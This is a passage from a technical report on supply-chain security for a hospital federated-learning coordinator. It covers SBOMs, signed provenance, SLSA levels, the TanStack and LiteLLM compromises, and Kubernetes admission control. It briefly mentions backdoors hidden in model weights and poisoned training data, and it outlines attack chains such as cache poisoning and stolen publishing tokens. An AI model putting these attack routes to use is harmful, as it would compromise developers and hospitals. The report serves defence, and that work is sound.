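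*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) examined the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI. Only 1,878 of them bundled such libraries directly, but 28% of PyPI depended on those packages in some way.

Even when a scanner finds a bundled library, the library's version number can be misleading. Operating system makers often repair an old version of a library without adopting the newer one. Debian 9's package of OpenSSL 1.1.0l, for instance, went through 11 revisions that fixed 25 CVEs, while the upstream version number stayed the same. A scanner that checks only the upstream version number reports flaws that Debian has already repaired.

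Alexopoulos and colleagues examined the 241 packages that bundle the library affected by one 2023 OpenSSL flaw. Based on OpenSSL's version number, 179 appeared vulnerable. The researchers reduced this to 102 by tracing each copy of the library to its exact origin. The package's Python code could reach the flawed function in only six.

Their method relies on packaging tools changing a library's labels but not its machine code. They compute a digest of the machine code and look it up in a database of operating-system packages. If there is no match, they assume that the maintainers compiled the library themselves and run a small program that queries the library for its version.

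On 217 library files, at least two thirds of the flaws that four existing tools reported were false alarms. The new method produced no false alarms and found 99.5% of the real flaws. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers used their own digest matching to establish the correct answer for 188 of the files.

Maintainers could make this investigation unnecessary by adopting PEP 770, a recent Python standard that lets a package carry its own SBOM listing the libraries inside it. Alpha-Omega (2025), which funds open-source security work, describes the standard as a remedy for "phantom dependencies", components missing from packaging records. The standard will help only as maintainers adopt it, and packages already on PyPI will mostly stay as they are.

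The problem extends to the machines that build the image. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) studied plugins for Jenkins, a widely used build server, and found 648 vulnerable copies of Java libraries inside 381 plugins. SBOM-based scanners would have missed or misidentified 54.6% of these copies, because some were absent from the plugin's records and others were recorded as a safe version.

### What even an accurate SBOM misses

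An SBOM can lead to an alert only after someone has published an advisory. Before FLARE's serializer flaw was discovered, even a perfect SBOM would have listed nvflare without any warning.

Scanners that check an SBOM also miss planted code until someone reports it. If the coordinator rebuilt its image on the morning of 24 March 2026 and took in LiteLLM 1.82.8, the SBOM would have listed that version correctly, and a scanner would have found nothing wrong with it. The report can take a long time to come, as it did for the malicious PyTorch Lightning versions. Attackers can also craft a project's files so that an SBOM generator misreads them and produces a false list, according to *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier studies.

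Code that programmers copy by hand leaves no package record. Reichmann and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 12.3% of the lines of code on GitHub in 2024 were copied and pasted. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) suggests listing such code as if it were a local copy of the original project, but this works only if the programmer remembers where it came from.

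SBOMs mostly leave out settings. In vantage6, for example, the danger from the predictable token secret depends on both the server's version and its configuration. Once the flaw was public, an SBOM would have led to an alert for every server older than 4.11.0, even if its operator had supplied a properly random secret and was never exposed. If another operator had copied a generated secret into the server's settings, upgrading would have cleared the alert but left the guessable secret in use. A cryptographic inventory might not have helped either, because it could correctly list the secret as 128 bits long without showing how few of those bits an attacker would have to guess.

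Similarly, an entry for a model can record its publisher and digest but cannot reveal a backdoor in its weights.

An SBOM describes one image but does not prove that the coordinator is running it. A hospital might receive an accurate SBOM for Monday's image while the coordinator runs Tuesday's. The SBOM should at least include the image's digest, so that someone with access to the coordinator can compare it with the digest of the running image.

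### Whether SBOMs are worth the effort

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, called the US government's earlier software rules "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). He argued that they put compliance ahead of security. The memo offers no data for this, but the research gives critics some support.

Zhou and colleagues checked 113 alerts in 16 repositories by hand and confirmed only nine. The other 104, or 92%, were false alarms, mostly because the program never used the flawed part of the library. One Ruby project triggered ten alerts for a large library, but it used only a small part that the flaws didn't affect. People who receive many such alerts tend to start ignoring them.

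Sixteen repositories is a small sample, and the researchers chose mostly projects with a typical number of alerts for their language. They also showed that scanners could improve by discarding alerts about functions the program never called, which cut the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine real ones. Doing this automatically requires advisories that name the flawed function in machine-readable form. The database for the Go language does this, but most advisories for Python packages do not.

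Supporters reply that an SBOM is most valuable after an incident, when staff need to find which images included a particular component. Suppose staff rebuilt the coordinator's image on 24 March with a malicious LiteLLM version, and again on 25 March after PyPI had removed that version. The newer image would look clean. If they had stored an SBOM for every image digest, they could identify the bad image with one search for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, even if it had since been deleted, without having to reconstruct its contents.

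Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java logging library that became public in 2021, shows how hard it can be to find vulnerable components. Reichmann and colleagues report that a patch was available after 16 days, but a US government review board warned that vulnerable copies could remain in use for "a decade or longer" because they were embedded so deep in other software. CISA writes that SBOMs significantly improve response times but gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

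The reply is persuasive for the coordinator, because generating and storing the lists takes little effort. But a component's absence from an SBOM is weak evidence that the software doesn't contain it. CISA's guidance says recipients should be able to conclude from a component's absence that a new flaw in it does not affect them. Today's SBOMs don't meet that goal, given their error rates for bundled and copied code.

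An SBOM generator can itself be compromised. Trivy is a scanner that also generates SBOMs, and a coordinator that used its malicious version 0.69.4 to make an SBOM could have exposed every credential the tool could reach. CISA now asks SBOM authors to record the generator's name and version. A coordinator that did so could search its stored SBOMs for Trivy 0.69.4 to find the builds that ran it.

### What the hospitals gain, and what attackers might

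A hospital that has the coordinator's SBOM can check for a new flaw without waiting for the coordinator to notice it. It can then ask a precise question, such as when the server will move from nvflare 2.7.1 to 2.7.2. It can also compare the lists for two nights and spot a new library that nobody had mentioned. Many hospitals already have some practice with SBOMs. 24x7, a trade magazine for staff who maintain hospital equipment, calls them a key tool for securing medical devices.

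The SBOM for the training image is even more useful to a hospital than the one for the server, because the training image runs next to the hospital's patient records. The hospital can also generate its own SBOM from the copy of the training image it receives and compare it with the coordinator's. It normally can't do this for the server image, so it has to rely on the SBOM the coordinator provides.

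The list can also help attackers. Anyone who reads "nvflare 2.7.1" in it can look up the same advisory as the defenders and learn which attack to try. Five hospitals hold copies, and a leak from any one of them would expose the list.

For ordinary components, the risk of sharing the list with the hospitals seems acceptable. Attackers often try an exploit without knowing the version, and an intruder inside the coordinator can read the versions directly. Withholding the list would therefore mainly hide it from the people who could warn of a problem. CISA's guidance allows suppliers to keep SBOMs from unauthorised parties, as long as authorised parties can still share them and load them into their security tools.

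Cryptographic inventories deserve stricter handling. CycloneDX has a field for the date a key or secret was created. An attacker who knew to the second when vantage6's predictable secret was created could search for it in under three minutes instead of a week, at the same billion guesses a second. The hospitals need to know which algorithms and certificates the coordinator uses, but not when it generated its secrets.

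### Official requirements

The US government brought SBOMs into federal purchasing in May 2021 with an executive order on cybersecurity. That July, NTIA published a list of minimum elements with seven data fields. On 29 July 2026, CISA and 17 partner bodies from the US and abroad replaced it with a list of 17 fields. The new fields include a digest for each component, its licence, the author's signature and the stage at which the author made the SBOM. The new list also covers dependencies at every level, while the old one required only top-level dependencies.

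CISA's list is non-binding guidance, and many tools do not meet even the older 2021 list. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) generated SBOMs for 10,000 repositories with GitHub's tool, and none fully satisfied the 2021 list because they lacked suppliers' names. An SBOM with every required field filled in can also create false confidence. In Wang and colleagues' tests, every tool filled in all the fields its format required, even the tools that missed most of the packages.

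Federal purchasing rules have loosened over the same period. Vought's memo of 23 January 2026 withdrew the two memos that had required software suppliers to follow a common process. Each agency now sets its own rules according to risk and may require an SBOM by contract. For cloud services, the memo advises agencies to ask for an SBOM of the running environment, which would also suit a federation's coordinator. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) warns that suppliers could face a different form from each agency.

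The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Under the act as adopted, this duty and most others apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026.

The act requires less than CISA asks for. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, and the manufacturer does not have to publish it. An SBOM that met this minimum could omit a library such as LiteLLM if it was installed only as a dependency of another package. The act applies to products placed on the EU market, so it would probably cover a company that sells federated learning software but not a group of hospitals that runs a server for its own research. Those hospitals would do better to require, in their agreement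 with the coordinator, a new SBOM for every image that includes all levels of dependencies and the image's digest.

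## Signatures and provenance: checking where the coordinator's software came from

An SBOM lists the contents of the coordinator's image, but it does not show who built the image or whether someone altered it afterwards. A digital signature on the image shows that the holder of a particular key vouches for its exact bytes. A provenance statement is also signed, and it records which source code went into the image and which build system produced it. Security writers often call these statements "attestations", but they are different from the hardware reports used in remote attestation.

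The difference between signatures and provenance matters when an attacker steals a project's credentials. The LiteLLM attackers used a stolen publishing token and seem to have bypassed the project's official build. With a stolen signing key, they could also have signed their packages, but they could not have obtained a provenance statement from the official build without breaking into it. Users who required that statement would have rejected the packages, provided that LiteLLM's genuine releases carried such statements.

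Provenance also fills a gap in SBOMs. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), explains that an SBOM covers what is in a file, while signed provenance also covers how the file was made, including the build tools.

### From build to verification

Suppose the hospitals' coordinator builds its training image on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions. It signs with Sigstore, an open-source system that issues short-lived signing credentials and keeps a public log of signatures. A build then goes through six steps:

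1. The service fetches one exact version of the source code and runs the build.
2. It computes the digest of the finished image.
3. It writes a statement containing the digest, the source repository and version, the build instructions and the service's own identity.
4. It issues a token confirming which project and workflow is running. (A workflow is a file of automated build instructions.) Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and certifies a new signing key for about ten minutes.
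5. The signing program signs the statement and discards the key.
6. Sigstore enters the signature in its log, with the time.

Because the key is short-lived, developers don't have to protect a permanent one. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face let developers sign models with long-term keys. Few did, probably because managing the keys was laborious and error-prone.

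A hospital that receives the image checks the signature and then compares the statement with what it expects:

| Check | Expected value | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | That of the image the hospital downloaded | Someone changed or swapped the image after the build |
| Signer | The coordinator's release workflow | Someone else signed the statement |
| Source | The main branch of the coordinator's repository | The image came from an altered copy of the code |
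| Builder | The build service the hospitals agreed on | Someone built the image on another machine |

The expected values must come from a source other than the statement, such as the hospitals' written agreement with the coordinator. An attacker can easily obtain a valid signature for an image built from their own repository, so a check that accepts any valid signature provides almost no protection.

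### What the transparency log adds

The ten-minute certificate has expired by the time a hospital checks the signature, but the log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. The coordinator can also search the log for unexpected signatures made in its name.

A log like this is useful only if its operator cannot quietly change it. Sigstore's log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each digest covers the two below it. With four entries whose digests are $h_1$ to $h_4$ and a hash function $H$, the digest at the top is

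$$\text{root} = H\bigl(H(h_1,h_2),\;H(h_3,h_4)\bigr)$$

Changing any entry changes the root. To confirm that the third entry is in the log, a hospital needs only $h_4$ and $H(h_1,h_2)$. It computes the root and compares it with the one the log's operator has signed. The number of digests it needs grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a log with a billion entries requires 30 digests, which take up less than a kilobyte. A dishonest operator could still show different roots to different people, but the hospitals could detect this by comparing the roots they received.

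### in-toto and SLSA

A statement about a build doesn't cover the steps around it, such as testing and packaging. The in-toto framework checks the whole sequence. *Signing is for the bad days* (2026) explains that the project's owner signs a "layout", which lists the steps, the keys allowed to perform each one, and what each step may take from the one before. Each step produces a signed "link" that records the digests of its inputs and outputs. The verifier checks for an unbroken chain of links from the source to the finished file. If the coordinator's layout required a security test and someone skipped it, the verifier would find a gap in the chain.

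Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification that grades how well a build and its provenance resist tampering. SLSA's *Build* sets out the levels in version 1.2, the current version:

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Provenance shows how the package was built | Against mistakes |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates signed provenance | Against tampering after the build |
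| L3 | The build platform is hardened | Against tampering during the build |

Version 1.2 also added a separate set of levels for source code. The highest, Level 4, requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch, according to SLSA's *Source*.

Software with a high SLSA level can still be unsafe. SLSA does not assess code quality or stop a producer from deliberately publishing malware, and a package's level is independent of the levels of its dependencies. If the coordinator's nightly rebuild had installed the malicious LiteLLM version on a perfect L3 platform, the resulting image would still have had accurate L3 provenance, because the coordinator's own build service would have built it from the coordinator's own source.

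### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. The malicious versions came through the project's own release workflow and carried valid provenance.

GitHub's *GHSA-G7CV-RXG3-HMPX* (2026), the official advisory, attributes the attack to three known classes of weakness:

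- **A misconfigured workflow.** TanStack automatically ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the trust it gave its own code.
- **A shared build cache.** The cache stored downloaded packages to save time. Outsiders' code could alter it, and the release workflow later used it.
- **An exposed identity token.** Once the attacker's code was running inside the release workflow, it could take the short-lived token that authorised publishing.

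The attack needed all three, according to TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley published the same day. The attacker proposed a change at about 10:49 and had altered the cache by 11:29. Nothing more happened until a maintainer merged two ordinary fixes at about 19:15 and 19:16. Each merge started the release workflow, and during each run the attacker's code published one malicious version of each package. The attacker did not steal an npm password or token, or change the release workflow.

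Both runs failed their tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but the attacker's code had already contacted npm directly. TanStack considers itself lucky that the malware broke the tests, because an attack that didn't might have continued for hours.

The malware ran when someone installed an affected package. It collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the keys developers use to log in to other machines. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware, which made it a worm. According to the advisory, anyone who had installed an affected version should treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential the installation could access. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) gives the incident a severity score of 9.6.

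TanStack had no alarm of its own, so it learned of the attack from outside. Its postmortem contains conflicting accounts of the discovery. According to the summary, a researcher working for the security company StepSecurity publicly detected the attack within 20 minutes, but according to the timeline, a different researcher reported it at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. Removing the packages took longer because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on. TanStack had to mark the versions as unsafe and wait for npm's staff to remove them.

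The postmortem does not give the number of downloads. One of the packages normally had about 12.7 million a week, or roughly 1,260 a minute, according to NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*. NewMaxx also reports that by the next day the worm had reached at least 169 packages on npm and PyPI, including two of direct interest to machine-learning teams: "mistralai", for using Mistral's models, and "guardrails-ai", for checking language-model output. The compromise of PyTorch Lightning, which was more relevant to federated learning, belonged to an earlier wave of the campaign. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket suspects TeamPCP, the group linked to the LiteLLM attack.

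One victim, the monitoring company Grafana Labs, faced a ransom incident as a result. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

### Why the checks passed

A user who compared the malicious packages with their provenance would have found nothing wrong. The digests matched because the provenance statements described the malicious files. The signer was TanStack's real release workflow, the source was the main branch of its real repository, and the builder was GitHub's hosted service. The statements correctly recorded where the build ran, but an attacker's code was running there too.

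Several reports described the packages as having SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) disputes this, because npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. Level 3 requires a platform that prevents one build from:

- placing false entries in a cache that another build uses;
- reaching the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance;
- influencing the environment of a later build.

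The attack violated all three rules. SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending their specification, but the rule against cache poisoning is explicit, and a platform that enforced it would have blocked the attacker's route into the release. The workflow would still have been misconfigured, and attackers could have used it in other ways, such as to steal credentials.

Level 2 is still worth having because it stops an attacker who uploads an impostor package but cannot run the project's build. The coordinator's operators should check which level its build service reaches, since a valid signature looks much the same at either level.

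### Reviewing the source

Requiring a second person to approve every code change would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the malicious code never entered the project's main source. Reviewers looking at the main branch would have seen two harmless fixes.

Auditing the workflows that ran outsiders' code might have helped. TanStack had never done so, although developers had long known the pattern to be dangerous. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack now lets only core maintainers change workflows and uses its cache more conservatively. A federation has a similar weak point if researchers at the hospitals can propose changes to the training code and the coordinator tests them automatically. Those tests should have no access to the release build's cache or credentials.

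Source review matters more when an attacker takes over a developer's account and changes the code itself. Requiring both source and build provenance would then force the attacker to get past a reviewer as well as the build system.

### Isolating builds and approving releases

At Level 2, users have to trust every developer who can influence the build, whereas at Level 3 they trust the platform instead. On GitHub, developers can work towards Level 3 by using a shared workflow that they cannot edit, but everyone then depends on whoever controls that workflow. If the coordinator's administrators control it, an intruder with their credentials could change it, so the hospitals would be safer with a workflow that an outside party maintains.

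*From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a presentation for the security foundation OWASP, warns that isolation introduces new kinds of failure, such as missing provenance statements and signature errors, but finds that container builds tolerate the extra time it takes. The delay would probably be acceptable for a coordinator that builds one image a night.

Another weakness, according to TanStack's postmortem, is that nobody reviews individual releases once a project has authorised its workflow to publish. *Staged publishing for supply-chain security*, from the npm project nuqs, describes an alternative in which a maintainer approves each release with two-factor authentication. This would have given TanStack a chance to notice 84 unexpected versions. A coordinator could add a similar step for training images, although someone who approves an image every night may stop looking closely.

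Monitoring takes less work. According to SLSA's analysis, an alert for packages published by failed workflow runs would have caught the attack within minutes. An attacker who left the tests intact would not have triggered that alert.

Two further sets of SLSA levels were still drafts in late November 2026. According to SLSA's *Current activities*, one would help detect tampering with the machines that run builds. The other covers dependencies, and its top level is meant to prevent a hostile package from corrupting the record of what went into a build.

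### Reproducible builds and independent rebuilders

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and settings gets the same bytes. Ordinary builds often differ in trivial ways, for example because they include the build time or list files in a different order. Once developers remove these differences, anyone can check whether two builds match by comparing their digests.

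An independent rebuilder repeats the build on its own machines and publishes the result. A rebuilder would not have shared TanStack's poisoned cache, so it would have produced clean packages from the same source. The mismatch with the published packages would have exposed the attack without anyone having to recognise the malware. Even if a build is not reproducible, users can install the rebuilder's copy to avoid a compromise of the original build system.

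One of the five hospitals could rebuild the coordinator's training image and send the digest to the other four. An intruder in the coordinator's build system would then have to break into the hospital's as well to avoid detection. But the digests would match only if both builders used the same dependency versions, base image and build tools, so the coordinator would have to stop taking the newest version of each dependency every night. On 24 March, builds at 10:30 and 11:00 UTC could have contained different versions of LiteLLM and so produced different digests, even if nobody had tampered with either build system.

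If that list includes a malicious version, both builds will contain it and their digests will match. Rebuilding detects tampering with the build but cannot show that the inputs were harmless.

### Provenance for trained models

Chaudhuri and colleagues define a build as any process that turns input files and settings into output files, which includes training a model. Their white paper describes Google's plan to adapt SLSA, Sigstore and Binary Authorization for Borg to AI. The last of these is Google's internal system for controlling which programs may run in its data centres.

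The white paper's main addition is data, since a model depends on its training data much as a program depends on its libraries. People usually clean, filter or relabel the data before training. An attacker could poison the data before collection, or a faulty program could mislabel it afterwards. The white paper therefore calls for a record of the data's original source and every transformation. It leaves confidentiality and the quality of the model's behaviour to other papers, so it offers limited help to hospitals that cannot reveal their data.

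*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a more detailed design from Intel Labs. A program alongside the training system computes the digest of every dataset, model and configuration file that the system reads or produces. The training runs in a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can report what it loaded. After each stage, the program signs a record of that stage with a key created inside the environment.

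Each record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain from a finished model back to the original data. The records go into an extended version of Sigstore's log, along with the expected digests. The verifier checks the signatures and file digests, then the hardware's reports on the training, and finally the history of the inputs.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system on two existing language models that they fine-tuned for particular tasks. It added less than 8% overhead during training, and verification work grew in proportion to model size. Storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. These figures are preliminary and lack the detailed measurements a federation would need to predict its own overhead. The prototype also protects data travelling between the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU), but support for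 checking the GPU itself was still limited.

Atlas does not yet cover federated learning. Spoczynski and colleagues propose connecting it to the OpenFL framework. They say it would need to track how the server combines updates, verify what the participants contribute, and maintain cryptographic proofs from one round to the next. They expect partial model updates and differential privacy to make this harder. Atlas also depends on the log and its verifiers being trustworthy, so in a federation the coordinator should not be the only party running them.

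### A record of one training round

A provenance record for a round needs enough information for the hospitals to detect the manipulations open to a compromised coordinator. No standard format exists in SLSA or Atlas, but the attacks on secure aggregation suggest what to include:

| Entry | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Digest of the previous round's record | A missing or replaced round |
| Digest of the starting model, signed by every site that received it | Different models for different sites |
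| Digests of the training code and image | Code that changed after the hospitals reviewed it |
| Selected sites, their public keys and weights, and any dropouts | Invented sites or false dropouts |
| Digest of each site's update, signed by that site | A missing or altered update |
| Digest of the aggregation program, and its settings | Altered software, a smaller minimum group or less noise |
| Digest of the resulting model | A model swapped after the round |

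Failed rounds need records too, since a falsely reported failure can expose a hospital's update.

In the earlier example, averaging all five hospitals' updates moved a parameter from 0.500 to 0.507, while leaving out hospitals B and E moved it to 0.540. With this record, B and E would notice that their signed digests were missing. But the coordinator could list all five digests and still publish 0.540, because the digests identify the updates but don't prove that the coordinator averaged them correctly.

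Secure aggregation gives hospitals a way to check the sum. The coordinator can send every hospital all the masked updates and any masks the protocol has already revealed to it, so each hospital can repeat the addition. In the three-participant example, anyone with the masked values 80, 89 and 52 can compute the correct total of 21 without learning the individual updates. Each hospital would then see everything the server sees, so the protocol has to remain secure even if the server colludes with a hospital. The hospitals would also have to download several model-sized files each round, which is feasible for five institutions but not for a million phones.

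A public log could reveal which hospitals took part and when. The digest of an unmasked update would also let someone check a guess about its contents. The hospitals should therefore record digests of masked updates and keep the log among themselves.

With differential privacy, the record can include how much noise the coordinator was supposed to add, but not the random numbers it used, since anyone who had them could subtract the noise. The hospitals therefore cannot fully check the noise step by repeating it.

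### Why trained models are harder to reproduce

A rebuilder can compile a program twice and get identical files, but training a model twice usually gives two different models, even with the same data, code and random starting values. This is partly because computers round most of a model's numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, the first addition gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00. The second does the same, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

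A GPU splits a large sum among thousands of small calculations, which may finish in a different order each time. The resulting differences in the sum are tiny, but each training step starts from the result of the last, so they can grow over thousands of steps. Two runs that nobody tampered with may produce equally accurate models with completely different digests. Developers can choose settings that fix the order of calculation, which usually slows training, but a different GPU or library version can still change the result.

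A looser comparison, such as checking that two models have the same accuracy, is weaker evidence because a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. In a federation, an independent rebuilder also lacks the hospitals' data, so only each hospital can repeat its own part of the training.

The coordinator's sum is easier to reproduce than the hospitals' training. Secure aggregation converts updates to whole numbers before adding them, and whole-number addition modulo $R$ gives the same total in any order. Hospitals that have the masked updates can therefore recompute the total and require the coordinator's to match it exactly.

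## Admission control on the coordinator's own infrastructure

Signatures, provenance statements and SBOMs protect the coordinator only if it checks them before the software runs. Staff could check them by hand for an occasional upgrade, but not reliably for an image that changes every night. An admission controller automates this. Whenever someone asks to start a program, it checks the program's image against a written policy and admits or refuses it.

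### From request to decision

Suppose the hospitals' coordinator runs its aggregation server in a Kubernetes cluster. Every request to start a container goes to the API server, the cluster's central service. As Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains, the API server can forward a request to add-on programs called webhooks before acting on it. "Mutating" webhooks, which can change the request, run before "validating" webhooks, which can only accept or reject it. A check on the server image might go like this:

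1. The nightly deployment asks the API server to start "fl-server:latest".
2. A mutating webhook looks up the tag in the registry and replaces it with the digest of the image behind it.
3. A validating webhook uses that digest to fetch the image's signature, provenance statement and SBOM.
4. It evaluates the policy.
5. It tells the API server to admit or refuse the image. If it admits the image, one of the cluster's machines downloads exactly that digest and starts it.

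Unless the admission controller replaces the image's tag with a digest, an attacker could move the tag to a different image after the check but before the download. Replacing the tag does not mean that anyone has reviewed the image, so the policy also needs a list of approved digests.

Kubernetes has built-in policies that can evaluate simple rules without a webhook. KubeDojo's *Module 5.4*, part of a training course, recommends them for rules that depend only on the request, such as requiring a digest instead of a tag. Verifying a signature means fetching it from a registry, so it needs an additional tool such as Kyverno.

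### When the controller is unreachable

If a webhook crashes or responds too slowly, its "failurePolicy" setting determines what happens to the request. According to the monitoring company groundcover, "Fail" rejects the request and "Ignore" lets it through. A second setting limits how long the API server waits for a response. In groundcover's example, the limit is five seconds.

The default is "Fail", according to the conference talk *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks*, but some products change it. KEDA, a tool that scales workloads up and down, defaults to "Ignore", according to an older version of its *Admission Webhooks* documentation. The hosting company Thalassa Cloud recommends "Ignore" for any webhook whose availability the operator cannot guarantee.

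This advice is reasonable for a webhook that catches configuration mistakes, but if the webhook is meant to keep out malicious images, an attacker who can crash or overload it can start any image. A coordinator should choose "Fail", because five hospitals lose little if a training round starts a few hours late.

"Fail" can also prevent the operator from restoring the webhook. If every copy of it stops, the API server may reject new copies because no webhook is running to approve them. Operators avoid this by exempting part of the cluster. The talk's example exempts "kube-system", the area for Kubernetes' own components. Anyone who can start a container in an exempt area bypasses the policy, so very few accounts should have that right.

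### A policy in six conditions

The coordinator's policy could admit an artifact $a$ only if it meets six conditions:

$$\text{admit}(a) = D(a) \wedge S(a) \wedge P(a) \wedge B(a) \wedge V(a) \wedge A(a)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so failing any one condition is enough for a refusal.

- **$D$, pinned digest:** the artifact's digest is on the coordinator's approved list.
- **$S$, signer:** an accepted signer has signed that digest.
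- **$P$, provenance:** the provenance statement names the expected source and builder.
- **$B$, bill of materials:** an SBOM exists for that digest.
- **$V$, vulnerabilities:** no known flaw scores 7.0 or higher, unless a written exception covers it.
- **$A$, age:** at least seven days have passed since publication.

The coordinator needs to apply the policy both before packages enter the build and when images are admitted to the cluster. The cluster's controller checks a finished image that the coordinator built and signed itself, so an image containing a malicious library would still pass the signer and provenance checks. To catch the library, the coordinator must check each package before the build, for example in a private copy of PyPI that holds only approved files. The age condition belongs mainly at this earlier point, since holding every nightly image for seven days would also delay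 the coordinator's own changes.

Adding conditions also increases mistaken refusals. If each of the six conditions wrongly refused 1% of good artifacts, independently of the others, the policy would refuse nearly 6% of good artifacts. Staff would then have to grant exceptions.

### Four cases

The table applies the policy to four kinds of package. It assumes that the project normally signs its releases with provenance and an SBOM, and that the coordinator's staff have just approved the new digest without noticing anything wrong.

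| Condition | Uploaded with a stolen token | Built by a hijacked release workflow | Old version with a known flaw | Version with an unknown flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned digest | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Accepted signer | **Stops it** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Source and builder | **Stops it** | Usually passes | Passes | Passes |
| SBOM present | Passes if the attacker adds one | Passes | Passes | Passes |
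| No serious known flaw | Passes until an advisory appears | Passes until an advisory appears | **Stops it** | Passes |
| Seven days old | **Stops it** | **Stops it** | Passes | Passes |

An unknown flaw passes every condition. FLARE 2.7.1 would have been in the last column on 27 April 2026. Two days later, after NVIDIA disclosed the dashboard flaw, the same release would have been in the second-to-last column.

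Pinning stops none of the attacks in the table because we assume that staff approved the new digest. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, checking hashes would not have caught the March attack on LiteLLM, since the malicious version was a genuine PyPI upload. Pinning protects a coordinator that has not yet approved the new version. During another attack on LiteLLM in October 2026, several of its container tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to infected images, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). A deployment that specified an older digest would have kept running the older image.

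### Whether provenance would have stopped the LiteLLM attacks

The March attack was a stolen-token case, but the table's assumption about provenance did not hold for LiteLLM. According to Dholakia and Jaff, the project was then publishing from the build service CircleCI. Packages on PyPI normally get provenance through Trusted Publishing, in which the build service identifies itself with a short-lived token. PyPI lists only GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState as supported services, so LiteLLM's genuine releases almost certainly had no PyPI provenance.

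A strict provenance condition would therefore have refused the genuine releases along with the malicious ones. A coordinator that needed LiteLLM would have had to exempt it, which would have let the malware in. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* notes that the malicious versions had no matching release tags on GitHub, so a simpler check for those tags might have worked.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release system. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes Trusted Publishing, signed container images and a separate repository for releases, with SLSA build provenance still to come. These changes would make a stolen PyPI token much less useful to an attacker.

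On 21 October, attackers took over the new release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that exposed a master key in May. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. In October the attackers used it to reach an internal tool that held a GitHub token with owner rights over all the project's repositories. They pointed the release workflow at a malicious repository, and the workflow built and signed version 1.107.0 from there.

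This makes the October attack a hijacked-workflow case, like the one against TanStack. The genuine signature showed that LiteLLM's release workflow had run, but not which repository had supplied the code. More detailed provenance might have revealed the unfamiliar source.

Comparing the package with its public source would have revealed a discrepancy. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the release did not match its tag, which pointed to code labelled 1.108.0. The package was closest to a later commit, but had five edited files and an extra folder. Genuine releases had four of the same edits, so requiring an exact match would have blocked those too.

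LiteLLM's attackers used stolen developer tokens both to start the malicious release and to approve it. This also contradicts the claim in Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) that attackers cannot use a compromised developer account to release a malicious package if a project publishes only through Trusted Publishing.

### How long to wait

The age condition is the only one in the table that stops both kinds of malicious release. Its value depends on how quickly someone finds and removes a bad version. If a bad version is available for $w$ hours and the coordinator rebuilds once a day at a random time, the chance that the rebuild picks it up is

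$$p = \frac{w}{24}$$

For three hours, that is 3/24, or 12.5%. The times from recent attacks give similar results:

| Malicious release | Time available | Chance for a daily rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March | 2 h 32 min | 10.6% |
| telnyx on PyPI, March | 3 h 42 min | 15.4% |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October | 1 h 43 min | 7.2% |
| LiteLLM container images, October | 2 h 40 min | 11.1% |

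The telnyx attack also followed the compromise of the Trivy scanner. The October times come from Wang and the others from PyPI.

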